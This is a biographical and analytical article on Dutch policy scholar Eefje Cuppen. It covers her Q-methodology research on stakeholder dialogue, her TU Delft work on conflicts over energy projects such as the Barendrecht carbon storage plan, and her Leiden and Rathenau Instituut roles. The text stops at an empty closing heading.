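# Eefje Cuppen's career, from research on stakeholder dialogue to directing the Rathenau Instituut

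## Training and doctoral research on stakeholder dialogue, to 2010

Eefje Cuppen is a Dutch policy scholar who has directed the Rathenau Instituut, the Netherlands' public institute for technology assessment, since 1 October 2022. She graduated from Eindhoven University of Technology in 2004, received a doctorate from VU Amsterdam in 2010 and then spent ten years at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). Since 2020 she has been Professor of Governance of Sustainability at Leiden University. She kept that chair for one day a week when she became director, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Professor Eefje Cuppen new director of the Rathenau Institute* (2022). Much of her research is about disputes over energy and the environment. Its central idea is that people who organise public decisions should bring disagreement into the open and use it as a source of knowledge.

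Technology assessment is the study of how a technology affects society, meant to inform politics and public debate. A stakeholder is a person or organisation that affects a decision or is affected by it. Participation means involving citizens and stakeholders in making policy or planning a project (Leiden University, 2022). Stakeholder dialogue is a form of participation in which stakeholders explore a problem together in an organised discussion, usually before anyone makes a decision. Cuppen's definitions are slightly wider. In *Q Methodology to Support the Design and Evaluation of Stakeholder Dialogue*, Cuppen (2013) also counts people who know a lot about the issue as stakeholders, and wants a dialogue to bring together people who would otherwise not meet.

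Cuppen studied Technology and Society at Eindhoven, a programme the university now calls Innovation Sciences. She then did her doctorate at VU Amsterdam's Institute for Environmental Studies. Her thesis, *Putting perspectives into participation*, was about designing a method for stakeholder dialogues on environmental issues, according to the short biography in PublicSpaces' *Eefje Cuppen*. The publication list in Leiden University's *Eefje Cuppen* includes two related articles from 2009, one on how scientists evaluate lay viewpoints on genetically modified food and one on a stakeholder dialogue about hydrogen.

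The thesis started from a problem in how organisers choose participants for dialogues. An organiser who wants a diverse group typically invites people from industry and an environmental organisation, a scientist and a civil servant. This produces a diverse group only if different kinds of organisation hold different views. Otherwise, a dozen organisations can bring only two or three perspectives, meaning coherent sets of views on an issue that people from different organisations may share.

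This matters most for what policy scholars call wicked problems, where the facts are uncertain and people disagree about both the goal and the means. Sustainable energy is one of Cuppen's examples. Someone who wants it to reduce dependence on unstable regions will favour different policies from someone who wants it to protect nature. Nobody can list all the relevant views on such a problem beforehand, so an organiser who picks participants by category is assuming, without research, which views are relevant.

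### Constructive conflict

Bringing together a diverse group is not enough, because groups tend to avoid conflict and talk about what their members already share, so they may never use their diversity. Cuppen's remedy was constructive conflict, a design principle under which participants first spell out their differing perspectives and then confront one another with the claims that follow from them. The purpose is learning, by which she meant a better understanding of the range of perspectives on a problem and its possible solutions. Participants may come to agree, but the organiser does not ask them to.

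The first of the method's three steps is selecting participants. Cuppen borrowed a definition of diversity with three parts: variety (how many perspectives there are), balance (how evenly the participants divide among them) and disparity (how far apart the perspectives lie). She wanted all three, which in practice means giving every perspective, including marginal ones, the same number of seats. By "marginal" she meant seldom heard in the main debate, regardless of how many people hold the perspective. A dialogue selected this way does not mirror the population and would be a poor substitute for a vote. She argued that people learn more from a view they have not heard before. But a view can be too foreign for a listener to do anything with it, so she also wanted participants who could bridge distant positions.

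In the second step, articulation, participants with similar perspectives meet in small groups to work out the reasons for their views, including assumptions they normally leave unspoken. Among like-minded people, they can do this without constantly having to defend themselves.

Confrontation comes only after this, in mixed groups, where Cuppen wanted people to argue about specific options, such as one particular way of turning waste into fuel, and not about whose perspective is right. A perspective is the way someone sees the problem, and evidence can't refute it, so a clash over perspectives ends in deadlock or personal friction. She drew on research on working groups, which had found that disagreement about the task improves performance on non-routine work, while personal animosity harms it. Experiments by Nemeth and colleagues gave her a second reason to insist on including people who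 really held each view. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in which the experimenters had assigned someone to play devil's advocate. Most of this evidence comes from work teams and laboratory groups, so its application to public controversies was still an untested hypothesis.

### How Q methodology works

To select people by perspective, Cuppen first had to identify the perspectives. She used Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935. Participants rank statements, and researchers then use statistics to group those who rank them similarly.

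The researcher first collects what people say about the issue in newspapers, reports and debates, then reduces this material to a few dozen statements that still cover its range. Each respondent sorts all the statements onto a fixed grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle. A respondent who likes ten statements very much must still decide which two go at the top. Respondents therefore judge each statement against all the others, whereas in an ordinary questionnaire they answer items one at a time.

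Q methodology then correlates people with each other across statements, whereas most survey research correlates questions with each other across people. Two respondents with identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and two with exactly opposite rankings have a correlation of −1. Factor analysis condenses these correlations into a small number of factors. Each factor represents a typical ranking that a cluster of respondents approximates, and a respondent's loading on a factor measures how closely their ranking resembles the typical one. Finally, the researcher interprets the factors by looking at which statements rank highest and lowest in each and at what respondents said in interviews.

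In an invented example of the arithmetic, three people rank seven statements on a grid that allows the scores 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −2. Anna and Carla work for different energy companies, and Bas works for an environmental organisation.

| Statement | Anna | Bas | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 |
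| G | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Because the grid is the same for everyone, each person's scores add up to 0 and their squares add up to 10. The correlation between two people is therefore 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences between their scores. Bas has only swapped Anna's top two statements, so D is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Carla has swapped Anna's top and bottom statements, so D is 16 + 16 = 32 and the correlation is −0.6. For Bas and Carla, D is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

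Suppose there are two seats. An organiser who invites one company and one environmental organisation may well pick Anna and Bas, who think almost the same. With the rankings in hand, the organiser instead gives one seat to Carla and the other to Anna or Bas, even if that means inviting two energy companies and no environmental organisation.

The method cannot reveal a view that none of the statements expresses. Two people can also put a statement in the same place for different reasons, so researchers combine the sorting with an interview. Researchers choose the number of factors partly by judgement, as Cuppen's use of the method shows.

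### Choosing participants for the Biomass Dialogue

The trial was a dialogue about energy from biomass, which is organic material such as crops, wood and manure used as fuel. It ran from May 2007 to May 2008, with a preparation phase and three workshops, and was meant to develop ideas for sustainable biomass chains in the Netherlands, from growing the crop or collecting the waste to using the energy. Biomass was controversial at the time, and one person could see a fuel as a climate measure while another saw it as a threat to food supplies in poor countries.

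Cuppen and three colleagues, Sylvia Breukers, Emmy Bergsma and Matthijs Hisschemöller, cut about 200 statements to 60 and piloted the set with five people who knew the debate. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, 75 people then sorted the statements on an eleven-point scale. When asked whether anything was missing from the set, few respondents thought so. *Nederlandse perspectieven op de duurzaamheid van biomassa* (Cuppen, Breukers and colleagues, 2008) lists interviewees from organisations including Greenpeace International, Oxfam Novib, Shell, Cargill and DAF Trucks. It names 24 people from businesses, 15 from knowledge organisations, 13 from government, 12 from civil society organisations, 6 from consultancies and 5 from trade and sector associations. To broaden the range of views, the interviewers asked each respondent to suggest someone who saw the issue differently.

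The average correlation between two rankings was 0.22, so the respondents agreed on little. Cuppen reports that the factor analysis "was not straightforward" and that the team went back and forth between different statistical procedures and the interview material until it had six factors it could interpret. Together these accounted for 46% of the variation in the rankings. For each of the six perspectives, the table gives the number of respondents who loaded significantly on it alone and the number of its adherents who later took part in the test of learning.

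| Perspective | Main idea | Respondents on this perspective alone | Dialogue participants in the later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all options open | Sustainability depends on the situation, so more knowledge comes first | 7 | 2 |
| Hit the brakes | Stop new applications until someone can guarantee that they do no harm in developing countries | 14 | 5 |
| Support small-scale innovative initiatives | Fund small entrepreneurs and practical application instead of more research | 3 | 2 |
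| Security of supply with certified second-generation biomass | Replace fossil fuels through a world market with certificates, using waste and woody material instead of food crops | 7 | 0 |
| Efficiency the goal, biomass a means? | Save energy first, and do not overrate biomass | 7 | 1 |
| Just do it, step by step | Act on present knowledge and learn along the way | 4 | 1 |

These add up to 42 of the 75 respondents. One more fitted none of the six perspectives, and the other 32 held a mixture of them. Quotations in the 2008 report illustrate how far apart the positions were. A respondent in the "Hit the brakes" group feared "a kind of new colonialism", while an advocate of small entrepreneurs complained that the Dutch keep writing reports and do nothing. The two entrepreneurial perspectives, the third and sixth in the table, were the marginal ones, since neither featured much in Dutch political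 debate at the time.

Cuppen, Breukers and colleagues (2010), in *Q methodology to select participants for a stakeholder dialogue on energy options*, compared their selection, which was based on the rankings, with a hypothetical one based on type of organisation. They concluded that the two procedures would very likely produce different groups, and that type of organisation is a poor stand-in for perspective because people from the same type held different perspectives. They also noted that some types were more mixed than others and that particular types dominated some of the perspectives. Affiliation therefore gives some indication of what a person thinks, but not enough to rely on. Nobody ran a second dialogue with participants chosen by organisation to see whether they learned less.

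The team wanted about 30 participants and invited 40, six or seven from each perspective. Only three respondents supported small-scale initiatives alone and only four supported step-by-step action alone, so the team filled those places partly with people who leaned towards these perspectives, using both the interviews and the loadings to find them. About 30 people came to at least one workshop, but only 15 attended the first, 17 the second and 11 the third. Despite the equal invitations, two of the three workshops had no adherents of the certified-biomass perspective.

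The organisers followed the three steps fairly literally in the workshops. They presented the six perspectives and told participants where each of them stood. Like-minded groups then judged the sustainability of several existing biomass chains and wrote down their reasoning, which mixed groups later added to or changed. People reached opposite verdicts on the same chain because they compared it with different things, whether a fossil fuel, another renewable source, another use for the same material, or some future situation. This is a good example of what Cuppen hoped to get from conflict, because an apparent clash of values turned out to rest partly on an unstated choice of baseline, which the participants could then discuss.

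### Testing whether participants learned

Organisers of dialogues usually evaluate whether the process was fair and whether people felt heard, and if so, they assume that participants learned. In *A quasi-experimental evaluation of learning in a stakeholder dialogue on bio-energy*, Cuppen (2012) called for evaluations with a measurable definition of the desired effect, a comparison group, and methods that suit the problem and that others can repeat. Earlier researchers had used repeated Q sorts to study the effects of deliberation, but often without a comparison group. For instance, Niemeyer's 2002 study of an Australian citizens' jury on a disputed rainforest road had none, so outside events could have caused the observed changes.

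For the biomass test, Cuppen approached the twelve participants who had attended at least two workshops, and eleven agreed to sort the same 60 statements again in July and August 2008. For each of the twelve, she looked for a non-participant among the original 75 who had ranked the statements most similarly in 2007. Twelve such people repeated the exercise. The design is quasi-experimental because she matched the groups instead of assigning people to them at random, which was hardly possible because the team had picked participants for their views.

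She pooled the 23 new rankings with the 75 old ones and ran the factor analysis again. This produced six factors that resembled the earlier six, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.97. She then averaged each person's loadings on all six factors, once for before the dialogue and once for after. The average rose among participants and fell among non-participants. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (F(1,21) = 16.91, p < 0.01), as were the rise and the fall separately. The groups had not differed before the dialogue. Eight individual loadings changed significantly among participants, six of them upwards, and five changed significantly among non-participants, all downwards. The changes in the group averages were small in absolute terms, and the article plots these averages on an axis that runs only from 0.15 to 0.25.

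Cuppen concluded that participants had come to understand the diversity of perspectives better and had used the six perspectives to bring some order to the 60 statements. She tentatively attributed the fall among non-participants to a year of bad news about biofuels during the food crisis, which may have blurred the views of people without such a framework.

The inference from a higher average loading to greater understanding is the most doubtful step in the argument. A loading expresses how closely a person's own ranking resembles a perspective, which is nearer to agreement than to comprehension. Someone with a loading of 0.6 on one perspective and 0 on the other five has an average loading of 0.10. If this person's ranking becomes an even blend, with a loading of about 0.245 on all six, the average rises to 0.245, although the six perspectives together account for as much of the ranking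 as before (the squared loadings add up to 0.36 both times). The measure therefore rises when people blend perspectives. They may well do so because they understand their opponents, but they may also be compromising or trying to be agreeable. Someone who came to understand the other side perfectly but rejected it as firmly as before would show no change. Cuppen would have come closer to measuring understanding by asking participants to rank the statements as an opponent would.

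She had other evidence for her reading. Participants wrote on the evaluation forms that they had learned about the perspectives on which others base their arguments, and one noted with apparent surprise that "even Shell" thinks in a nuanced way. But they were writing to the organisers, who had handed out a report on the six perspectives and built the workshops around them. Participants had therefore practised with the categories on which she then scored them, and Cuppen acknowledges that Q methodology was part of the intervention as well as the measuring instrument.

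The sample further limits the result. It has only 23 people, eleven who took part in a single dialogue and twelve who did not. Five of the eleven participants came from the "Hit the brakes" perspective and none from the certified-biomass one. Matching on the first ranking makes the groups similar in their opinions, but it does not rule out that people who give up two or three days for workshops are more curious than people who do not. Cuppen was also evaluating her own method. Even so, the test gives reasonable evidence that the dialogue changed how regular participants ordered the issue, and weaker evidence that the change improved their understanding. It does not show which element of the dialogue's design was responsible, because there was no second dialogue with a different design.

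The test measured only participants' views, so it did not show whether dialogue changes decisions. Nobody tracked what ministries or companies did afterwards, or compared a policy made with such a dialogue to one made without it. The workshops did produce material that a policymaker could have used: a list of criteria for sustainable biomass on which everyone at the first workshop agreed, three partial visions of the future, and a route to each. The team also hoped to identify concrete actions that would suit several perspectives, but ran out of time.

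Cuppen did not judge dialogues by their influence because a group that moves quickly to a usable recommendation may have solved the wrong problem, which is the more serious risk with wicked problems. This is a persuasive argument about how to design a dialogue, but it does not explain why a government should act on the results. Cuppen herself listed the translation of such insights into policy as an unsolved question. The Biomass Dialogue could not do much to answer it, because researchers had organised the dialogue within two research projects and no particular decision depended on it. The energy projects she later studied at TU Delft did involve such decisions, as well as opponents who had become involved without being invited, and there she came to argue that protest has a value of its own.

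## Research on conflicts over energy projects at TU Delft, 2010 to 2020

Cuppen worked in TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, where she became an associate professor. There she researched conflicts over energy projects, where the opponents live near the site and often hear about the plan only after a company has drawn it up. After her thesis she studied a plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht. This case made her realise that existing methods of participation fell short, according to *Gebruik conflict als een bron van kennis* ("Use conflict as a source of knowledge"), a January 2018 interview by Katrijn de Ronde and Josta van Bockxmeer for the energy news service Energeia.

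### Carbon storage under Barendrecht

Two depleted gas fields lie under Barendrecht, a town of about 46,000 people near the port of Rotterdam. In 2006 Shell began preparing to fill them with carbon dioxide from its refinery in the port. The national government wanted demonstrations of carbon capture and storage, which keeps the gas out of the atmosphere by putting it underground, and allocated €30 million to the project in November 2008.

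Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2010), in *Stakeholder participation practices and onshore CCS*, reconstructed what happened from documents, visits and nine interviews. Shell had discussed the plan with the municipality since early 2007 but did not hold a public meeting until February 2008. About 60 people came, half of them professionals. A second meeting in April drew about 250 people, who had more questions than Shell could answer in one evening. When the municipality held its own meeting in February 2009, more than 1,100 people came. A local party also organised a petition and a protest march.

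The authorities responded mainly with more research. The national government paid for four independent experts to answer the municipality's questions, and in April 2009 an official committee concluded that Shell's environmental impact assessment was complete and had evaluated the safety risks properly. The municipality still rejected the plan. It had doubts about safety, and it also asked why the first such project had to be in a densely populated town that had already put up with many infrastructure projects, and why public money should go to a polluter. A change in the law had moved the decision to the national level and allowed the minister to overrule the municipality. The ministers commissioned three more reports and approved the project on 18 November 2009. When they came to Barendrecht to explain their decision, an audience of 600 booed and whistled. The cabinet fell in February 2010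 for unrelated reasons, and in November its successor cancelled the project for lack of local support.

In *How stakeholder interactions can reduce space for moral considerations in decision making*, Cuppen, Brunsting and colleagues (2015) looked for the cause in how the parties dealt with each other. They argue that a "goal-rational meta-frame" dominated from the start. A frame is the set of beliefs and values through which someone views a project. In this one, roughly, the parties took the goal as given and discussed whether the project was a sound means to it. Residents' concerns about procedural justice (who decides, and how) and distributive justice (who bears the burdens and who benefits) didn't fit this frame, and each exchange on its terms reinforced it.

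The municipality, for example, was afraid of being called emotional and kept promising to decide on "facts and figures", according to Brunsting and colleagues. A council that feels badly treated but is heard only on technical points will ask for another technical report. The experts then answer the technical question, but the council is still dissatisfied and raises another. Cuppen and her co-authors wanted policymakers to recognise their own frame and to design meetings in which people can express other ones.

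This account is plausible, but residents' safety concerns were not only a way to express complaints about justice. In a survey of Barendrecht residents by CATO-2 (2012), a Dutch research programme on carbon storage, the measured factors together explained 53% of the variation in attitudes to the plan, and perceived safety was an important one. The survey suggests that many residents might have opposed the plan even after a fairer procedure. It doesn't refute Cuppen, though, because how safe people think a project is may depend on whether they trust the company and the government.

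Other papers explain the cancellation in more political terms. *Analysis of a prominent carbon storage project failure* (2015) attributes it to a lack of solid outside support and to delays that made the project lose momentum. *Contentious governance around climate change measures in the Netherlands* (2021) compares Barendrecht with a wind farm off the Dutch coast, where local opponents made similar complaints about the procedure and collected more than 53,000 signatures, but lost. In Barendrecht, well-timed lobbying about the lack of local support, helped by the fall of the cabinet, made the difference. The cancellation is therefore poor evidence that decision-makers had finally taken the residents' moral concerns seriously.

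### RESPONSE and the shale gas debate

From 2015 Cuppen led RESPONSE, a research programme on how decision-makers could use conflicts over energy projects instead of avoiding them. Her team included the ethicists Udo Pesch and Behnam Taebi and the economist Aad Correljé. The Dutch research council NWO funded the programme, and eight public and private partners paid 25% of the research budget, according to *Veel gedoe om iets?!* (2020), a TU Delft magazine in which the team summarised its results. Working with them gave the researchers access to meetings that outsiders don't normally see. The partners had no say over methods or results and could not forbid publication, though they could delay it to protect commercially sensitive information. The team acknowledged that such cooperation still steers research to some extent.

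Shale gas, natural gas trapped in rock, was one of the main cases in this research. Companies release the gas by fracturing the rock ("fracking"). The British company Cuadrilla applied for an exploration permit in the province of Noord-Brabant in September 2008, and at first it met few difficulties. Then people began to worry about drinking water and earth tremors. Municipalities declared themselves "shale gas free", which had no legal force but showed their attitude, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Broadening the debate on shale gas*.

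*Normative diversity, conflict and transition* (Cuppen, Pesch and colleagues, 2016) traces how this quarrel over local risks grew into a national debate about whether the country needed the gas at all. In a 2017 presentation, *Controversen in de energietransitie*, Cuppen identified two underlying disagreements, one over the role of gas in the energy transition and the other over how to weigh local against national interests in defining the public interest. A separate study, *Fracking the Debate*, describes how fracking went from "business as usual" to a potential environmental risk. The government eventually postponed extraction indefinitely.

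The authorities had followed the rules, but the rules did not cover whether anyone needed the gas. The protest put that question on the agenda. It also showed that people could mean different things by the same word, since "safety" could refer to clean groundwater or to the absence of earthquakes. Cuppen, Remmerswaal and colleagues (2014) had already described the controversy as a kind of "external peer review". In *Responsible Innovation in Energy Projects*, Correljé, Cuppen and colleagues then proposed using the various stakeholders' values as the starting point for redesigning a project.

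### The argument for protest as participation

When de Ronde and van Bockxmeer asked how to design participation so that it prevents resistance, Cuppen replied that they were assuming participation was the answer. *The value of social conflicts* (Cuppen, 2018) explains why she had come to doubt that it was. She criticises invited participation, which an authority, company or research institute organises on its own terms. The dialogues she had designed for her thesis were of this kind.

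Cuppen starts from the claim that conflict over energy is unavoidable. Choosing a technology commits a society to it for a long time, the effects are uncertain, and people disagree about what matters most. So no plan will meet everyone's standards, however good the participation process is.

She then applies the three usual reasons for participation to protest. First, people have a democratic right to speak and be heard, which protesters are using. Second, participation supplies knowledge that planners lack, and protest can too. She draws on Arie Rip, who in 1986 described controversies as informal technology assessment, because the opposing sides examine a project's effects and sharpen their claims. Third, participation should make a plan easier to carry out, and taking a conflict seriously may do the same. Cuppen cites a disputed motorway in Antwerp, where the conflict came back stronger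 the more policymakers tried to suppress it. She concludes that if protest serves the same purposes as participation, it is a form of participation that citizens organise themselves.

This shows that protest can serve those purposes, not that it usually does. The Antwerp case is evidence that suppressing a conflict does harm, but only weak evidence that having one does good. Cuppen also cites research on conflict in teams. In her thesis, she had used such research to argue for separating disagreement about the task from personal animosity, but no one at a protest march has the job of keeping them apart. Conflict can also spread bad information. Brunsting and colleagues report that in Barendrecht a local politician said 100,000 people could die, while a minister called carbon dioxide "completely harmless".

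Conflict can also harden positions. By the end of 2009 the parties in Barendrecht were too polarised for a useful dialogue. Cuppen responds to this worry in the Energeia interview by saying that she isn't telling anyone to seek conflict, and that a quarrel is not a problem as long as people keep talking. She thinks deadlock arises when one side ignores the other, shows no sincere interest or turns the other's concerns into something they are not. The last of these fits Barendrecht well. But the parties there kept talking, through a discussion platform, expert sessions and public meetings, and it didn't help. She gives no way to tell early which quarrels will end like this.

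Cuppen's argument also depends on showing that invited participation leaves out some concerns and groups. Organisers invite people for a purpose of their own and set the agenda to suit it. A resident who objects to how the government chose the site has little to contribute to a workshop on where to put the turbines. People also often form an opinion only when a plan affects their own surroundings, so some of the groups and values that will matter don't exist yet when the organiser draws up the invitations. Groups against shale gas, for instance, emerged after companies had announced projects.

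The Q methodology Cuppen used in her thesis also has this timing problem, because it records the views people hold on the day of the interview. She now wanted research that follows a dispute over time, for example through social media, instead of "snapshot methods such as surveys". In the thesis the organiser stages the conflict, but by 2018 she was writing about existing conflicts that the authorities have to learn from.

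*A spatial perspective on public participation in Danish municipal wind turbine planning* (2021) provides some independent support for her criticism. It examined three projects and found shortcomings in perceived fairness and a powerful role for developers. But Denmark's participation requirements were limited, so this is mainly evidence against too little participation. Cuppen's claim also covers participation at its best. She gives reasons for this but doesn't compare projects with and without such participation.

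### Formal and informal assessment

Pesch, Correljé, Cuppen and Taebi's *Energy justice and controversies* (2017) describes two ways a society judges a project. Formal assessment consists of official procedures such as permits, cost-benefit analyses and environmental impact assessments, which cover values that regulations already recognise. Informal assessment takes place in action groups, in the media and on the street, where people judge the project by their own standards.

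The two routes involve different ideas of fairness. An official treats everyone alike under neutral rules and has authority because the law grants it. Residents want the decision to reflect their particular circumstances, and many think the people who live with a project should have the main say in it. An official who offers the standard compensation may therefore think the matter is settled, while the residents are still waiting for someone to acknowledge what they are giving up.

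When a concern has no place in the formal procedure, people raise it informally, which the Delft researchers call overflow. They call it backflow when concerns raised this way change the decision or the rules. Without backflow, participation is a formality. Cuppen told de Ronde and van Bockxmeer that residents often become involved so late that they can, so to speak, only choose the colour of the wind turbine.

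TU Delft researchers used a 120-megawatt wind farm along the N33 road in Groningen as their example. The developer began an environmental impact assessment while the two municipalities still had serious doubts, hoping that the results would win them over. The municipalities realised that a favourable result would make it harder to refuse. After the national government gained the power to take over coordination, action groups held their own information meetings and went to court. By then the assessment was itself part of the dispute, because the choice of sites to study had already influenced the outcome. Trust and recognition were what the researchers call "orphan values", which citizens expect someone to protect but no formal method covers. Other sites were considered, but the project went ahead after a ruling by the Council of State. Jörg Radtke found a similar pattern in seven German cases,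 where planners acknowledged people's attachment to a landscape but did not take it into account in the design.

Backflow depends partly on the community engagement managers who deal with residents on behalf of energy companies and authorities. Elisabeth van de Grift, a doctoral researcher on the team, had managers rank 57 statements and found three views of the job. Some see themselves as go-betweens who represent residents inside their own organisation. Others treat engagement as part of managing the project, and a third group follows the law and thinks it has no mandate to defend local interests. Cuppen sided with the go-betweens and said a company should value them as highly as its lawyers.

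It is less clear whose views should flow back. Protest favours people with time, money and contacts, and Barendrecht's politicians had help from a professional lobbying firm. Cuppen concedes in the interview that those who shout loudest often determine the impression people get, while a large group goes unheard. She says someone has to leave the office, ring doorbells and find out what the others need. This is sensible, but it is invited participation again, because a company or authority sends that person.

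In the 2018 article she suggests representing discourses instead of people, so that each line of argument is heard regardless of how many support it. The Biomass Dialogue gave each perspective an equal number of seats for much the same reason. This approach is a good way to find overlooked arguments, but it doesn't establish how much weight a minister should give each one, and Cuppen leaves that question to further research. She is more confident about how to treat tactical behaviour by protesters. She argues that people with an interest in a project know things that others don't, so researchers should study their tactics instead of trying to exclude them.

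Perlaviciute and Squintani (2023), in *Time to talk about values, time to say no*, found that the more people opposed a local project, the more they wanted to take part in decisions about it, whatever their values. Opponents are therefore also likely to be overrepresented in invited participation, such as official meetings.

### How one dispute shapes the next

In *When controversies cascade* (2020), Cuppen and six colleagues analysed conflicts in the Netherlands and Switzerland and called the influence of one dispute on another "controversy spillover". She had already given Dutch examples in the Energeia interview. Near the Drentse Monden wind farm, where people used to dig peat, residents felt that outsiders were once again exploiting their region. In Groningen, residents were supposed to get a high-speed rail link in return for decades of gas extraction, but they never got it.

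Spillover can also occur between technologies. Cuppen expected the disputes over shale gas and Groningen gas to strongly affect opinion on geothermal energy, which uses heat from underground. Most people consider geothermal energy renewable, but it also involves drilling, and some very deep projects need fracking. A developer may therefore handle its own procedure very well and still face anger about someone else's project. However, it is hard to prove that one dispute caused another, because both may stem from the same distrust of the national government.

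The most practical objection to Cuppen's position is that protest delays projects the country needs. The Energeia interviewers reminded her that the turbines have to go somewhere. She answered that there will always be winners and losers, and that what matters is whether the decision rests on good grounds. In many projects, she said, there had been room to choose another site. A government could also tell a region how many megawatts it has to supply and ask residents for proposals. If spillover from forcing through one project makes the next one harder, some delay now might save time later, but she gives no estimate of that trade-off.

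Cuppen's proposal works best where residents accept the target but disagree about how to meet it. If they reject every option, someone still has to overrule them, and TU Delft concedes that at some point no offer may satisfy opponents. Cuppen gives the authorities good reasons to listen first, but she doesn't provide a rule for deciding when they have listened enough. Whether protest leads to better rules for later projects also remained an open question, which she took up at Leiden in a 2023 study of onshore wind.

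## The Leiden chair and the appointment to the Rathenau Instituut, from 2020

Cuppen became Professor of Governance of Sustainability at Leiden University's Institute of Public Administration in 2020. She studies how researchers, businesses and the public work together on large changes such as the energy transition. One of her questions is how to cut carbon dioxide emissions fairly, according to Leiden University Fund's *Equitable sustainability transitions*. She kept her earlier view of conflict at Leiden. Leiden University's *Eefje Cuppen Discusses Wind Energy Opposition in Dutch Podcast* (2020) reports her argument that conflicts are good, and that anything that claims space in a country as crowded as the Netherlands will cause one.

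She also helped to start Liveable Planet, one of eight interdisciplinary programmes that Leiden University launched in 2020, according to the university's *Liveable communities*. She led it with an archaeologist, an anthropologist and an environmental scientist. Leiden University notes that the four leaders first had to develop a common language. Within two years the programme had more than 100 members from all the university's faculties and had started two "living labs", where researchers and stakeholders look for local solutions together. Cuppen later remarked that lecturers aren't good at the kind of interdisciplinary work they ask their students to do.

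Cuppen also advised the government as a member of a committee, led by the former National Ombudsman Alex Brenninkmeijer, that investigated how to involve citizens in climate policy and whether a citizens' forum would help. A broad group of parties in parliament had asked for the investigation, and the committee had to report before the 2021 elections, according to Leiden University's *Eefje Cuppen in advisory committee to investigate participation in climate policy* (2021). A citizens' forum is a form of invited participation, which Cuppen had criticised in 2018 but evidently still thought worth improving.

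### The inaugural lecture

Cuppen gave her inaugural lecture, *Over post-its zonder impact en het belang van een goed conflict* ("On post-its without impact and the importance of a good conflict"), on 31 October 2022. The post-its are the sticky notes on which people write their ideas at participation meetings.

Cuppen explained the argument in a Leiden University interview, *Participation on the sustainability transition is still too ad hoc*. She still gave the three usual reasons for participation, which she had applied to protest in 2018, but in the lecture she asked why participation so often goes wrong in practice.

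She answered that organisers improvise. They don't think enough about when and how to use participation, or how to make sure the results are used. They also tend to keep it separate from the bodies that decide, such as the municipal council or parliament. Her example was a municipality that organised participation on where to put wind turbines and deliberately kept it apart from the council's decision-making. She accepted that there may have been good reasons for this, but participants couldn't tell what would happen to their input, and she thought this would discourage people from taking part again.

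This failure differs from the one she had found in Barendrecht, where residents' moral concerns did not fit the terms of the discussion. A municipality could let people raise any concern and still ignore everything they said if nothing connected the meeting to the decision.

Cuppen's remedy is to anchor participation in the decision-making process by settling its purpose, its timing and the use of its results beforehand. She does not address the difficult part in the interview, which is how far a council should bind itself. Unlike the council, the people who come to a workshop are not elected, and Perlaviciute and Squintani found that opponents of a project are especially keen to take part. A council that promises to follow the outcome gives these people more power than their neighbours. If it promises nothing, their input ends up having no impact. It could instead announce which choices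 are still open and explain afterwards what it did with the input. That would deal with Cuppen's complaint about unclear influence, though probably not with the anger of people whose advice the council rejects.

### Did conflict over wind turbines change Dutch institutions?

In 2018 Cuppen had argued, mainly from individual disputes, that conflict is useful. In *To wind up changed*, De Looze and Cuppen (2023) tested this claim on a larger scale by asking whether conflict over onshore wind had changed Dutch institutions between 2013 and 2022. By institutions they meant both formal rules, such as laws and policies, and informal norms of behaviour.

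De Looze and Cuppen studied the whole sector instead of particular wind farms, since disputes influence one another. They used the international literature to list reasons why people oppose wind energy. These concerned what people object to, who can take part in decisions and how. They then went through national agreements, industry codes of conduct and annual evaluations sentence by sentence, looking for changes that matched these complaints. They also interviewed 17 experts for 45 to 90 minutes each, asking whether conflict had contributed to the changes.

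| Complaint | Change between 2013 and 2022 | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local people bear the costs and others get the profits | Local funds, discounts for residents and co-ownership; a national aim of 50% local ownership | The aim is not binding |
| Harm to nature | More ecological studies; a 2021 court ruling that requires an extensive environmental impact assessment | The ruling delayed projects |
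| Noise, flicker and other nuisance | Better technology | No rules oblige developers to use it |
| Damage to the landscape | More attention to the area in spatial planning, and landscape improvements as compensation | The turbines still change the landscape |
| Exclusion from decisions | Citizens' groups gained a voice in national policy; thirty regions now draw up energy strategies | Organisers often leave out people who disagree or are hard to reach |
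| Poor information and token consultation | Codes of conduct require early and open communication; active participation became the norm | Annual evaluations often measure only financial participation |

The regional energy strategies are the best evidence for Cuppen's claim. Since 2019, thirty regions have had to work out where and how to generate renewable energy on land. Provinces and municipalities had pushed for this after seeing national planning lead to conflict, and an interviewee from the wind energy association said the change came directly from those experiences. However, the regions are not a formal layer of government, which may make decisions harder.

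Early schemes often paid the farmers who provided the land, so some villagers profited while others had only the disadvantages. This caused further conflict, so developers and municipalities moved towards financial arrangements that benefit the wider community.

Most of the changes were informal. The new norms were often so vague that developers and policymakers interpreted them differently, and de Looze and Cuppen call it "dubious" how far anyone applied them. Some interviewees blamed a lack of capacity among civil servants. Others blamed the conflict itself, saying that officials who start out wanting to do better lose heart when the criticism becomes extreme. This is a problem for Cuppen's position because it means conflict can prevent the learning she values it for.

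De Looze and Cuppen conclude that conflict can have positive value and lead to institutional change. Their evidence supports this modest claim, but it doesn't establish how much of the change was due to conflict. They made no comparison with a country or technology that had less conflict, and they relied heavily on what interviewees believed about causes. Only one of the 17 interviewees represented people who live near turbines. They acknowledge that conflict may sometimes have only sped up a trend that had already begun. The 2021 ruling applied European law, so it is weak evidence that policymakers had learned from protest.

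The pattern in the table is also less favourable to Cuppen than the number of changes suggests. Institutions changed most where money, studies or a new procedure could address the complaint, and least where people objected to the noise or sight of the turbines. Residents who did not want a turbine nearby were therefore more likely to get a share in it than a rule that kept it away. De Looze and Cuppen report that conflicts became more intense despite the changes, perhaps because opponents had learned how to block a project. This gives little support to the hope that learning from conflict will make the next project easier, though Cuppen never promised that such learning would bring peace.

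### Fairness and energy models

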